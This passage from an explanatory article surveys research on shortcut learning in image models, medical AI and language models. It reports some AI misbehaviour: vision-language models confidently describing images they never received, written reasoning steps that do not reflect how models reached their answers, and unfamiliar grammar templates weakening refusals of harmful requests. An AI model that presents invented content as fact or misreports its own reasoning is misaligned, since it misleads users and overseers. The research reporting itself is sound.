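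To measure whether such traces interfere with recognition, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the most similar images in a stored collection. They changed the processing of the stored images in two opposite ways. In the first arrangement, images of the correct class share the test image's processing and images of other classes don't. In the second, the wrong classes share it and the correct class doesn't. The distraction score is the difference between the two accuracies:

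$$\Delta_p = |A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}|.$$

An encoder that ignored processing completely would score zero, and one whose accuracy fell from 80% in the first arrangement to 70% in the second would score 10 points. Real collections don't sort their compression settings as neatly as these arrangements do, so the score measures how far the traces can interfere under deliberately extreme conditions.

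To test the effect of the camera, the researchers used existing photographs taken with different types of camera. For example, given a smartphone picture, the encoder had to find a picture of the same subject taken with another type of camera.

They also varied the strength of the correlation in the training data. As Sina describes it, they defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability $\pi$ and a random one otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 at several values of $\pi$.

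As $\pi$ rose, the network's accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same class-by-class scheme. The rise strongly suggests that the network used compression to identify the object. The network's internal signals also carried more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers hadn't manipulated. Learning one invisible cue apparently made the network more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

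At low values of $\pi$, however, the network lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images, and the natural correlation is weak. The researchers measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. V was 0.047 in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a version with about 21,000 classes. In the experiment, V was roughly equal to $\pi$, so the natural association corresponds to a $\pi$ of about 5% to 7%. At that strength, compression alone probably reduces a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly, though many weak traces together could reduce it more.

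A further experiment used web photographs and left their compression settings unchanged. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images each, with a natural, stronger or weaker correlation between subjects and camera or file data. The network trained on the strongly correlated set was the most affected by traces of this data and recognised subjects least well. The network trained on the weakly correlated set was the least affected and recognised subjects best. The experiment is closer to ordinary use, but strengthening the correlation meant concentrating each setting in 40 topics, which may also have changed the variety of pictures the network was trained on.

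### Answers about images that aren't there

A vision-language model can also take clues from the question. In *MIRAGE*, a March 2026 preprint, Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models questions about images without supplying the images. The models often described the missing image anyway and reasoned from the invented details, with no sign of uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect and report very high rates of it in all the frontier models they tested.

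The models also scored well on image benchmarks without the pictures. This is the same kind of check as the hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI, which predicted the relation between two sentences from only one of them. If a model can answer a question without the picture, a correct answer is poor evidence that it interpreted the picture.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-choice benchmark with the images and 60% without them. Guessing would give 25%, so the model can get 35 of its 55 points above chance from the text alone. The 80% score therefore greatly overstates what the benchmark reveals about vision. But the model may still have used the images when it had them. The text and the image can lead to the same answer, so removing the image doesn't show which one the model used when it had both. A better test would keep the question and swap the image for one that changes the correct answer.

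Asadi and colleagues found that a model's explanation based on an imaginary picture could be indistinguishable from a correct explanation of a real one. A fluent description of a shadow on a lung therefore doesn't show that the model detected a shadow.

Good scores and invented descriptions may have different causes. The scores could come from clues in the wording, general knowledge about which answer is most likely, or benchmark questions that appeared in the training data. Only the wording clues clearly resemble the annotation habits in SNLI. General knowledge can be a good basis for a guess, and memorising a question need not involve any correlation.

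None of these possibilities explains why a model describes an image it never received, since it could guess the right answer and still note that the image was missing. The model may have learned to respond to image questions with descriptions because nearly all such questions in its training came with an image. Training may also have rewarded direct answers more than objections to the question. Comparing scores with and without images cannot distinguish these explanations, but training otherwise identical models with and without examples of missing images could test the first.

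## What errors have misleading correlations caused in medical AI?

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Low-risk patients could take antibiotics at home, while high-risk patients needed hospital care. Caruana (2017), who took part, recalls in his lecture slides that neural networks were the most accurate method. But the team judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one visible weight.

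The warning came from another method in the comparison, which learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. The rule fitted the data because doctors considered asthmatic patients very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek care sooner.

Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while 20% of those with asthma would die under ordinary care but only 5% under intensive care. If the asthmatic patients all receive intensive care, hospital records show them dying half as often as the others, and a network trained on those records rates them as low-risk. If a hospital acts on that rating and sends them home, 20% of them die.

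Asthma did lead to better survival here, through the treatment, so the correlation isn't spurious in the causal sense. But it is unstable, and using the model to assign treatment would break the correlation. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that a model with this pattern would suit a health insurer but would need to be corrected before it guides treatment. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem.

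*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to pneumonia risk in a study of accurate models that people can understand. One such model, the generalised additive model, adds up a separate curve for each feature, so developers can inspect and edit each curve. In such a model, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work. The 1990s network had probably learned this too, but the rule-learning method had missed it. Removing asthma from the network's inputs would therefore have left other dangerous patterns in place.

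### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Treatment can also leave a visible trace in an image. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a patient who has one has usually been diagnosed already. A model that looks for drains will do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

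Differences between hospitals are harder to see. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well convolutional networks perform across hospital systems. These were research models, tested on simulated pneumonia screening. Their performance varied substantially from one hospital system to another, according to the summary in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The networks may have gained accuracy by recognising each hospital's images, as with the two skin clinics and their rulers. But patients and equipment also differ between hospitals, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a network used marks that identify the hospital.

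X-ray classifiers developed during the COVID-19 pandemic provide a clearer example of failure. Researchers needed them quickly and often took the images of infected and uninfected people from different collections. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that the resulting models could rely on confounders instead of signs of disease. According to *Drop the shortcuts*, one confounder was the token, a marker that staff place in the image to show, for instance, which side is left.

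*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* shows how severe these errors can be. The researchers took all their COVID-19 images from one collection, but took the other images from one collection for training and another for testing. The table gives the results for VGG19, a convolutional network. Sensitivity is the share of COVID-19 images it labelled correctly, and specificity is the same share for the other images.

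| COVID-19 compared with | Source of other images, training | Source of other images, test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | NIH X-ray | Chest X-ray2017 | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| Healthy | Chest X-ray2017 | NIH X-ray | 96% | 1% | 48% |
| Pneumonia | NIH X-ray | Chest X-ray2017 | 98% | 9% | 53% |
| Pneumonia | Chest X-ray2017 | NIH X-ray | 96% | 50% | 73% |

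In the first two rows, the network labelled nearly every healthy chest from the new collection as COVID-19. It had apparently learned what the healthy collection in its training data looked like and treated everything else as disease. Its high sensitivity doesn't show that it could detect COVID-19, since a classifier that labelled every image COVID-19 would have 100% sensitivity. The patients may also have differed between collections, but a network that had learned the signs of COVID-19 shouldn't find them in nearly every healthy person. These were research models.

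In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained and tested research models on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset, with different parts of the images blanked out. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. When a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the models still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia.

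Some of this performance could reflect real signs of disease, since fluid can show at the edge of the lungs and an enlarged heart, another of the conditions tested, lies partly outside them. Such signs don't easily explain why models trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions. Some unfamiliar effect of the masking may have contributed, but Sourget and colleagues reasonably suspect spurious correlations.

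The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. At least on this dataset, models got little useful information from the rest of the eye. Models trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while those given only the disc scored 0.78.

### Inferring one tumour marker from another

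A shortcut can also be a real biological feature of the disease. Doctors choose some cancer treatments based on biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Detecting these biomarkers normally requires a molecular test. Developers hope to predict them from ordinary microscope slides instead, which would be faster and cheaper.

In 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues published a study of AI cancer tools in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They compared leading machine-learning approaches on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The models often achieved high overall accuracy, but frequently by relying on features that accompany a biomarker rather than on the biomarker itself.

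The university gives the example of BRAF, a gene whose mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a change in the length of short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can learn to predict the mutation from accompanying features such as MSI. The following made-up figures for 1,000 tumours show how well that can work.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours with MSI | 100 | 100 |
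| Tumours without MSI | 40 | 760 |

A model that detects MSI perfectly and ignores BRAF can predict a BRAF mutation in every tumour with MSI and in no others. It classifies 860 of the 1,000 tumours correctly and has an AUC of 0.80. Among the 200 tumours with MSI, however, it is wrong in half of the cases, and its AUC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

Dawood, Minhas and colleagues tested real models this way, within groups such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers, and found that accuracy fell substantially. Some drop is expected even for a model that detects BRAF directly, because it could also use MSI to improve its overall score and would lose that advantage within the group. The important measure is how far the remaining accuracy exceeds chance, because the companion marker can't account for that excess.

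They also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. For certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored around 75%. A hospital that already records the grade would gain only about five points from the models on those tasks. The losses among high-grade breast cancers suggest that the networks were using grade, though the similar scores don't prove it.

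Whether the link between BRAF and MSI counts as spurious depends on how the model is used. The link is biological and may hold at every hospital, so it could be good enough for choosing which samples to test first. But it fails when a patient has only one of the markers, and a doctor choosing a drug for that patient needs to know which one. The University of Warwick accepts using these tools in research, drug development and triage but says they should not replace molecular testing. The study concerned systems for possible future use, and the researchers want them tested on subgroups before anyone considers them for routine care.

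Technical differences add to the problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, still names generalisability as the central barrier, partly because of differences in staining, scanners and patient populations. In one study it describes, the researchers had to stop their model from relying on which project a sample came from and which glass slide held it. The review also warns against blaming the model for every disagreement with a laboratory test, because the different laboratory methods for determining MSI sometimes disagree with each other.

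### Recognising the machine

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) shows that hospitals can't avoid differences between scanners just by buying the same scanner model everywhere. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The study used calf images of 295 people from two machines of the same model. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

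Each machine left its own marks on its images. For example, broken sensors on one and mistimed sensors on the other produced different streaks. Bender and colleagues removed as much of this as they could, and the visible differences shrank. The score for how strongly the images depend on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but stayed higher than the scores for the patient's sex (0.103) and the disease (0.043).

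After these corrections, a network could still tell the two machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 from only a 3-millimetre square of the image at several wavelengths of light, and 0.74 at one wavelength. The machines' marks must therefore have been spread through the image, so cropping out one region wouldn't remove them.

The researchers then varied how strongly the machine correlated with the disease in the training data, measuring the correlation by the phi coefficient, $\varphi$. If half of the subjects are ill and half were scanned on each machine,

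$$\varphi = P(\text{machine 1} \mid \text{ill}) - P(\text{machine 1} \mid \text{healthy}).$$

A strength of 0.5 thus means that 75% of the ill subjects and 25% of the healthy ones were scanned on the same machine. On such data, a classifier that recognises the machine and ignores the leg would have an AUC of 0.75. Detecting the disease itself gave an AUC of only about 0.77, so the shortcut was nearly as accurate and far easier to learn. Hermann and colleagues found that networks were most inclined to use a shortcut when it was both highly predictive and highly available, as it was here.

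Networks trained at that strength did well on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one, but their performance dropped as the correlation weakened or reversed. They tended to classify people scanned on machine 1 as ill and people scanned on machine 2 as healthy. The bias was already noticeable at a strength of 0.25, and at 1 the predictions depended entirely on the machine. Networks trained without the correlation performed about equally well on both.

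Bender and colleagues had to create these correlations by choosing which subjects to include. In the full data, about 55% of the people scanned on machine 1 and 49% of those scanned on machine 2 were ill, so the machine was not a useful clue to the disease. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such correlations occur in practice. A similar one could easily arise if a hospital scanned its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, because the sensors would have worn in between. The classifiers were research models, although one of the machines had the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in Europe. The machines were also different versions, so they may differ more than two machines of the same version would.

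### Does a model that can infer race, sex or age also use it?

Networks can infer facts about both patients and machines from medical images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network could recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with exceptional accuracy. They saw this as a potential cause of unequal performance.

A team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School reported a related finding for cancer slides in December 2025. According to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the team tested four pathology models still under development on slides from 20 types of cancer. In about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, accuracy differed between groups defined by race, gender or age. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and subtypes of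 breast cancer in younger patients.

Yu says that the models extract demographic information from the slides and rely on it. The gaps alone don't show this, because a model can do worse on a group it can't recognise. The team suggests that one cause is that some groups contributed fewer slides, which gives a model fewer examples of cancer in those groups to learn from. But gaps sometimes appeared even between groups with similar numbers of slides. The team suggests two further causes: some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models may use mutations that are more common in certain groups as a sign of the cancer type.

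The types of error a model makes can help distinguish these explanations. A model that treats belonging to a group as evidence of disease will tend to raise more false alarms in that group and miss fewer cases, whereas a model trained on too few examples from the group will tend to raise more false alarms and miss more cases. The photoacoustic classifiers showed the first pattern, with too many positive results on one machine and too many negative results on the other.

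Many published comparisons report only one kind of error. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that links X-rays with text on 48 findings in PadChest. The underdiagnosis rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 findings. These gaps are large, but without the false alarm rates, readers cannot tell whether the model used age or the disease was harder to see in one group. The largest gap, 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, is based on only 163 images of that finding, so the result for one of the age groups may depend on a handful of patients.

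Inferring these attributes can help a model predict disease. As a baseline, Sourget and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray, without the image. The classifiers' scores ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Doctors also use age as evidence, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes one when the relation between age and disease in the training data differs from that in the patients the model is meant for.

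Some evidence links the encoding of demographic information more directly to unequal results. Cajas and colleagues cite a study in which models that encoded this information more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the models fairer. At Harvard, Yu's team used a training method that teaches a model to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. According to Caruso, it reduced the disparities by around 88%. This is the strongest sign that the models had been using demographic information, but it doesn't prove that they had. The method also gives the model extra training in telling cancers apart, which could narrow the gaps on its own.

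The photoacoustic experiment, however, shows that a network can encode a feature without letting it affect the diagnosis. When the machine and the disease were uncorrelated in training, the early layers still carried plenty of information about the machine, but the classifications didn't differ notably between machines. The same could well be true of race or sex, although this experiment didn't test them. An earlier paper, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), reported that photoacoustic models can also become biased by sex.

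Mass General Brigham's *Researchers reduce bias in pathology AI algorithms using foundation models* describes a 2024 study in which standard pathology systems performed differently across demographic groups. Foundation models, which learn from much larger collections and represent slides in more detail, partly reduced the differences. This is indirect evidence that encoding demographic information is not enough to cause a performance gap, because if it were, the more detailed representations should have widened the gap.

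The gaps also vary widely between tasks. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found gaps of less than 2% by age and sex for skin images. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the rate of missed cases differed by 3% between the sexes but by 43% between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. The model's use of age could explain the 43% gap, but so could a shortage of young patients with the disease.

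Tests for encoding can also give false positives. Cajas and colleagues applied 13 detection methods to the internal signals of several networks given chest X-rays, and found signs of sex, age and race. But three of the methods also gave positive results on artificial data that contained no such information. Of the other ten, between two and five detected each attribute. Under their framework, a network's signals are a shortcut risk if they reveal more about the attribute than the diagnosis explains. That definition would also flag the photoacoustic networks that encoded which machine was used but diagnosed people fairly.

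### Have these errors reached patients?

Researchers found the errors described here, and none of their studies tested a product that a regulator had cleared for sale. In the pneumonia case, the developers chose not to use the neural network on patients. In *AI Pathology Models Exhibit Demographic Bias in Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, the OECD treats the bias in the Harvard study as a plausible risk and notes that the coverage reported no injuries.

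Cleared products may do better, particularly if their makers tested them at hospitals that contributed no training data. But clearance alone doesn't rule out a shortcut. To check for one, regulators or hospitals would need the product's false alarms and missed cases broken down by site, machine type and patient group.

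## Which misleading correlations do language models learn?

A language model is a network that learns from a large body of text, often by predicting the next word. After this stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model can learn misleading correlations at either stage.

The simplest spurious feature in text is a single word. For an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers kept only favourable restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance and unfavourable ones that didn't. A model trained on the 4,038 remaining reviews learned to predict a favourable verdict whenever "ambiance" appeared.

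Other cues involve more than one word, such as the overlap between two sentences, the grammatical form of a question, or two names that often appear together. In multiple-choice tests, the position of an option can be a cue. If C is the right answer to 40% of the four-choice questions in the training data, a model that always picks C scores 40% on them without using the question, while random guessing scores about 25%.

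### Word overlap and the HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied word overlap in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis. In the MultiNLI dataset, a premise usually entails a hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. They suspected that models were using three heuristics instead of working out the meaning. The last two columns of the table count the MultiNLI training examples that fit and contradict each heuristic.

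| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Example where this is wrong | Fit | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

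The overlap heuristic is right in 89% of the examples where it applies. The other two are right in about 95%, which is also how often the background matches the bird in Waterbirds. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model can handle these without abandoning the heuristics by learning another shortcut that treats this difference as a sign of contradiction.

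To test whether models use the heuristics, the researchers built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. For each heuristic, half of the pairs fit it and half contradict it. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something unlikely.

Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the heuristic gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. One of them, BERT, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

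BERT probably had the information it needed, since earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognise birds on a grey background but relied on the scenery when there was some.

### How later models do on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues gave the same test to chat models in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024). The last three columns show accuracy on the pairs where each heuristic gives the wrong answer.

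| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, with three worked examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

GPT-4 did far better than BERT but still made many mistakes on the subsequence pairs. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the constituent pairs to 94% but lowered its score on the subsequence pairs to 61.3%.

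A model can score low on these pairs without using the heuristic. With three worked examples in the prompt, the small model ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS pair. But it also scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it was probably giving the same answer regardless of the sentences. Llama 2 70B did too well on ordinary pairs to have been doing this.

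Worked examples hurt Llama 2 70B, but *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did badly on HANS without examples and much better with a few. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MultiNLI, where overlap usually means entailment, while Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken theirs from the benchmark they were testing. Madaan and colleagues also used models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which may have needed examples just to learn the answer format.

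Negation words also still act as a cue. When Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of this drop may have other causes. The premise usually says nothing about colours, so "neutral" is a defensible answer, and accuracy also fell to 67.4% when the researchers padded the sentences with phrases like "red is red", which contain no negation.

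### Do reasoning models still use these cues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. They deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after deletion} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

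For example, RoBERTa, an older model trained on MultiNLI, scored 87.8% on the complete pairs and had an $R$ of 72. Since chance is 33.3%, this implies that it still scored about 73% when the pairs had no nouns.

The models that answer directly had an $R$ of 36 to 72 on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. The difference doesn't seem to come from the models memorising MultiNLI during pretraining. Where the researchers could search the pretraining text, they found more of ANLI's premises than of MultiNLI's, and pairs whose premise appeared in that text didn't hold up better than the others.

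To rule out memorisation more directly, they collected new pairs based on text written after 1 September 2026. Some of the hypotheses were in MultiNLI's style, and others lacked its best-known cues.

| What the models received | MultiNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences (accuracy) | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Nouns deleted ($R$) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept ($R$) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

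All eight models had a higher $R$ on the MultiNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing. When only nouns and verbs remained, the advantage reversed in all seven models that took this test. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", which are among MultiNLI's strongest cues, so the models had probably been using them. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as length, and most pairs had only one person checking the label.

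Without nouns, Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern, with an $R$ of 50 on MultiNLI-style pairs and 42 on the others. On the older datasets it was the exception, keeping about as much of its performance on ANLI (38) as on MultiNLI (43). A test of one model on 400 items per dataset is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but it suggests that reasoning before answering doesn't stop a model from using wording cues when it has little other information.

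The models did much better with complete sentences. Every model scored at least 93% on pairs without the cues, so the models can draw these inferences from meaning. Like testing vision-language models without the image, the deletions show only which clues a model can use.

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't necessarily use every step. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic of the form $(a-b) \times c$, with the subtraction written out as a separate step, and reports that the models skipped this step more often when the value of $c$ gave a clue to the answer. Skipping it is sound when $c$ is 0, since the answer is then 0 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. But the written steps were not a reliable guide to how the models reached their answers.

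### Grammatical patterns that stand for a subject

Grammar can act as a shortcut even when no single word does. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. If questions about geography tend to share a template, a model may learn to associate that template with geography. In the paper's example, a model still answers "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

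In a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Each type of fact had its own template, deliberately worded so vaguely that only the choice of template indicated the type of fact. One template, for example, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" to link two things. The models then had to supply the second half of each fact, using either the usual template or one from another subject area. The table gives the scores of the 13-billion-weight Instruct model, where 1 is perfect.

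| Wording | Usual template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed the score as long as the template stayed the same, but switching to another subject's template cut it by about half. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the 1-billion-weight model and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-weight model. Models showed the same pattern with and without instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests.

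The Paris example is an extreme case. When the prompt was made of random words, the model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time, even with the usual template. A familiar template could override the meaning of a fluent sentence much more easily than it could make up for random words.

The vague wording also makes the models' behaviour partly reasonable. A person has both a birthplace and an occupation, and a prompt for something "associated" with that person doesn't specify which. In training, the template was the best available clue. Some of the fall from 0.94 to 0.40 may therefore come from ambiguous prompts, which would matter less for ordinary questions where the requested fact is clear.

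Shaib and colleagues also tested models on more natural instructions from FlanV2, a public fine-tuning dataset. On a tweet sentiment task, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with templates they classed as familiar and 0.48 with the others, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, they classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording. A model that fails with one wording often fails with a close variant, so some of this gap would appear even without a link between grammar and subject.

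The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They found that unfamiliar combinations of grammar and subject could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that models failed more often on math word problems with complex sentences, and that simplifying the sentences corrected some of the wrong answers. But complex sentences may simply be harder to interpret, so this is weaker evidence of a learned association than the experiment with switched templates.

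### False facts from names that appear together

Associations between names are mostly useful to a language model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in the pretraining text, the more likely a model is to recall it correctly. But these associations can mislead the model when a prompt concerns a less common name. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives an example where the context specified Elon Ganor but the model gave a much higher probability to Elon Musk.

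In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reproduced this kind of error with invented people. They generated 20,000 profiles, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise it was random. At $\rho = 0.9$, guessing from the surname is right for at least 90% of people, including those the model has never encountered.

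The researchers trained models on half of the profiles and fine-tuned them to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused less often and recalled facts about familiar people less accurately. Models with 1 billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty also got worse at detecting false answers, because the surname let the model make a guess that would often be right and present it confidently as knowledge, whether or not it had learned the fact.

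Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in existing models, including GPT-5, using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. They measured how closely the names in a question and a model's answer are associated by counting Wikipedia articles:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}.$$

If one name appears in 100 articles, another in 50, and both in 30, then $J = 30/120 = 0.25$. The models were more confident in answers with a higher $J$, and gave the same answer more consistently when asked ten times. This alone isn't a fault, since names that often appear together often do have the relationship in question. More worryingly, most methods of detecting false answers from two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, did barely better than chance for the most strongly associated names.

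Correlations can mislead language models even when the models have the right facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because his name and the theory often appear together. Eight combinations of model and reasoning setting had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% across 2,925 questions. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

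Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices. One of their examples is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which suits the short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Their theory explains these mistakes by frequency. In simplified form, with $\pi$ for how often an association appears in pretraining and $q$ for how strongly it leads to its answer,

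$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{correct}}} \times \frac{q_{\text{shortcut}}}{q_{\text{correct}}}.$$

If the shortcut association is 20 times as common as the correct one, and each leads equally strongly to its answer, the wrong answer is about 20 times as likely as the correct one. This assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two answers. If a model used the decisive fact, and that fact made the correct answer 100 times more plausible relative to the wrong one, the odds would be 5 to 1 in favour of the correct answer.

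The theory therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive fact, but not why the model ignores it. Hu and colleagues based the everyday questions on a collection of word associations, not on counts from the models' training text, so these results don't prove that frequency is the cause, though it remains plausible.

### New correlations from fine-tuning

Developers can also introduce a misleading correlation when they fine-tune a model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately put a spurious pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. In one dataset, only the good answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, the correct answers to arithmetic problems all lay between 1 and 5.

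The researchers compared three fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO uses single answers marked as good or bad. The researchers used nine datasets and trained 162 models in total.

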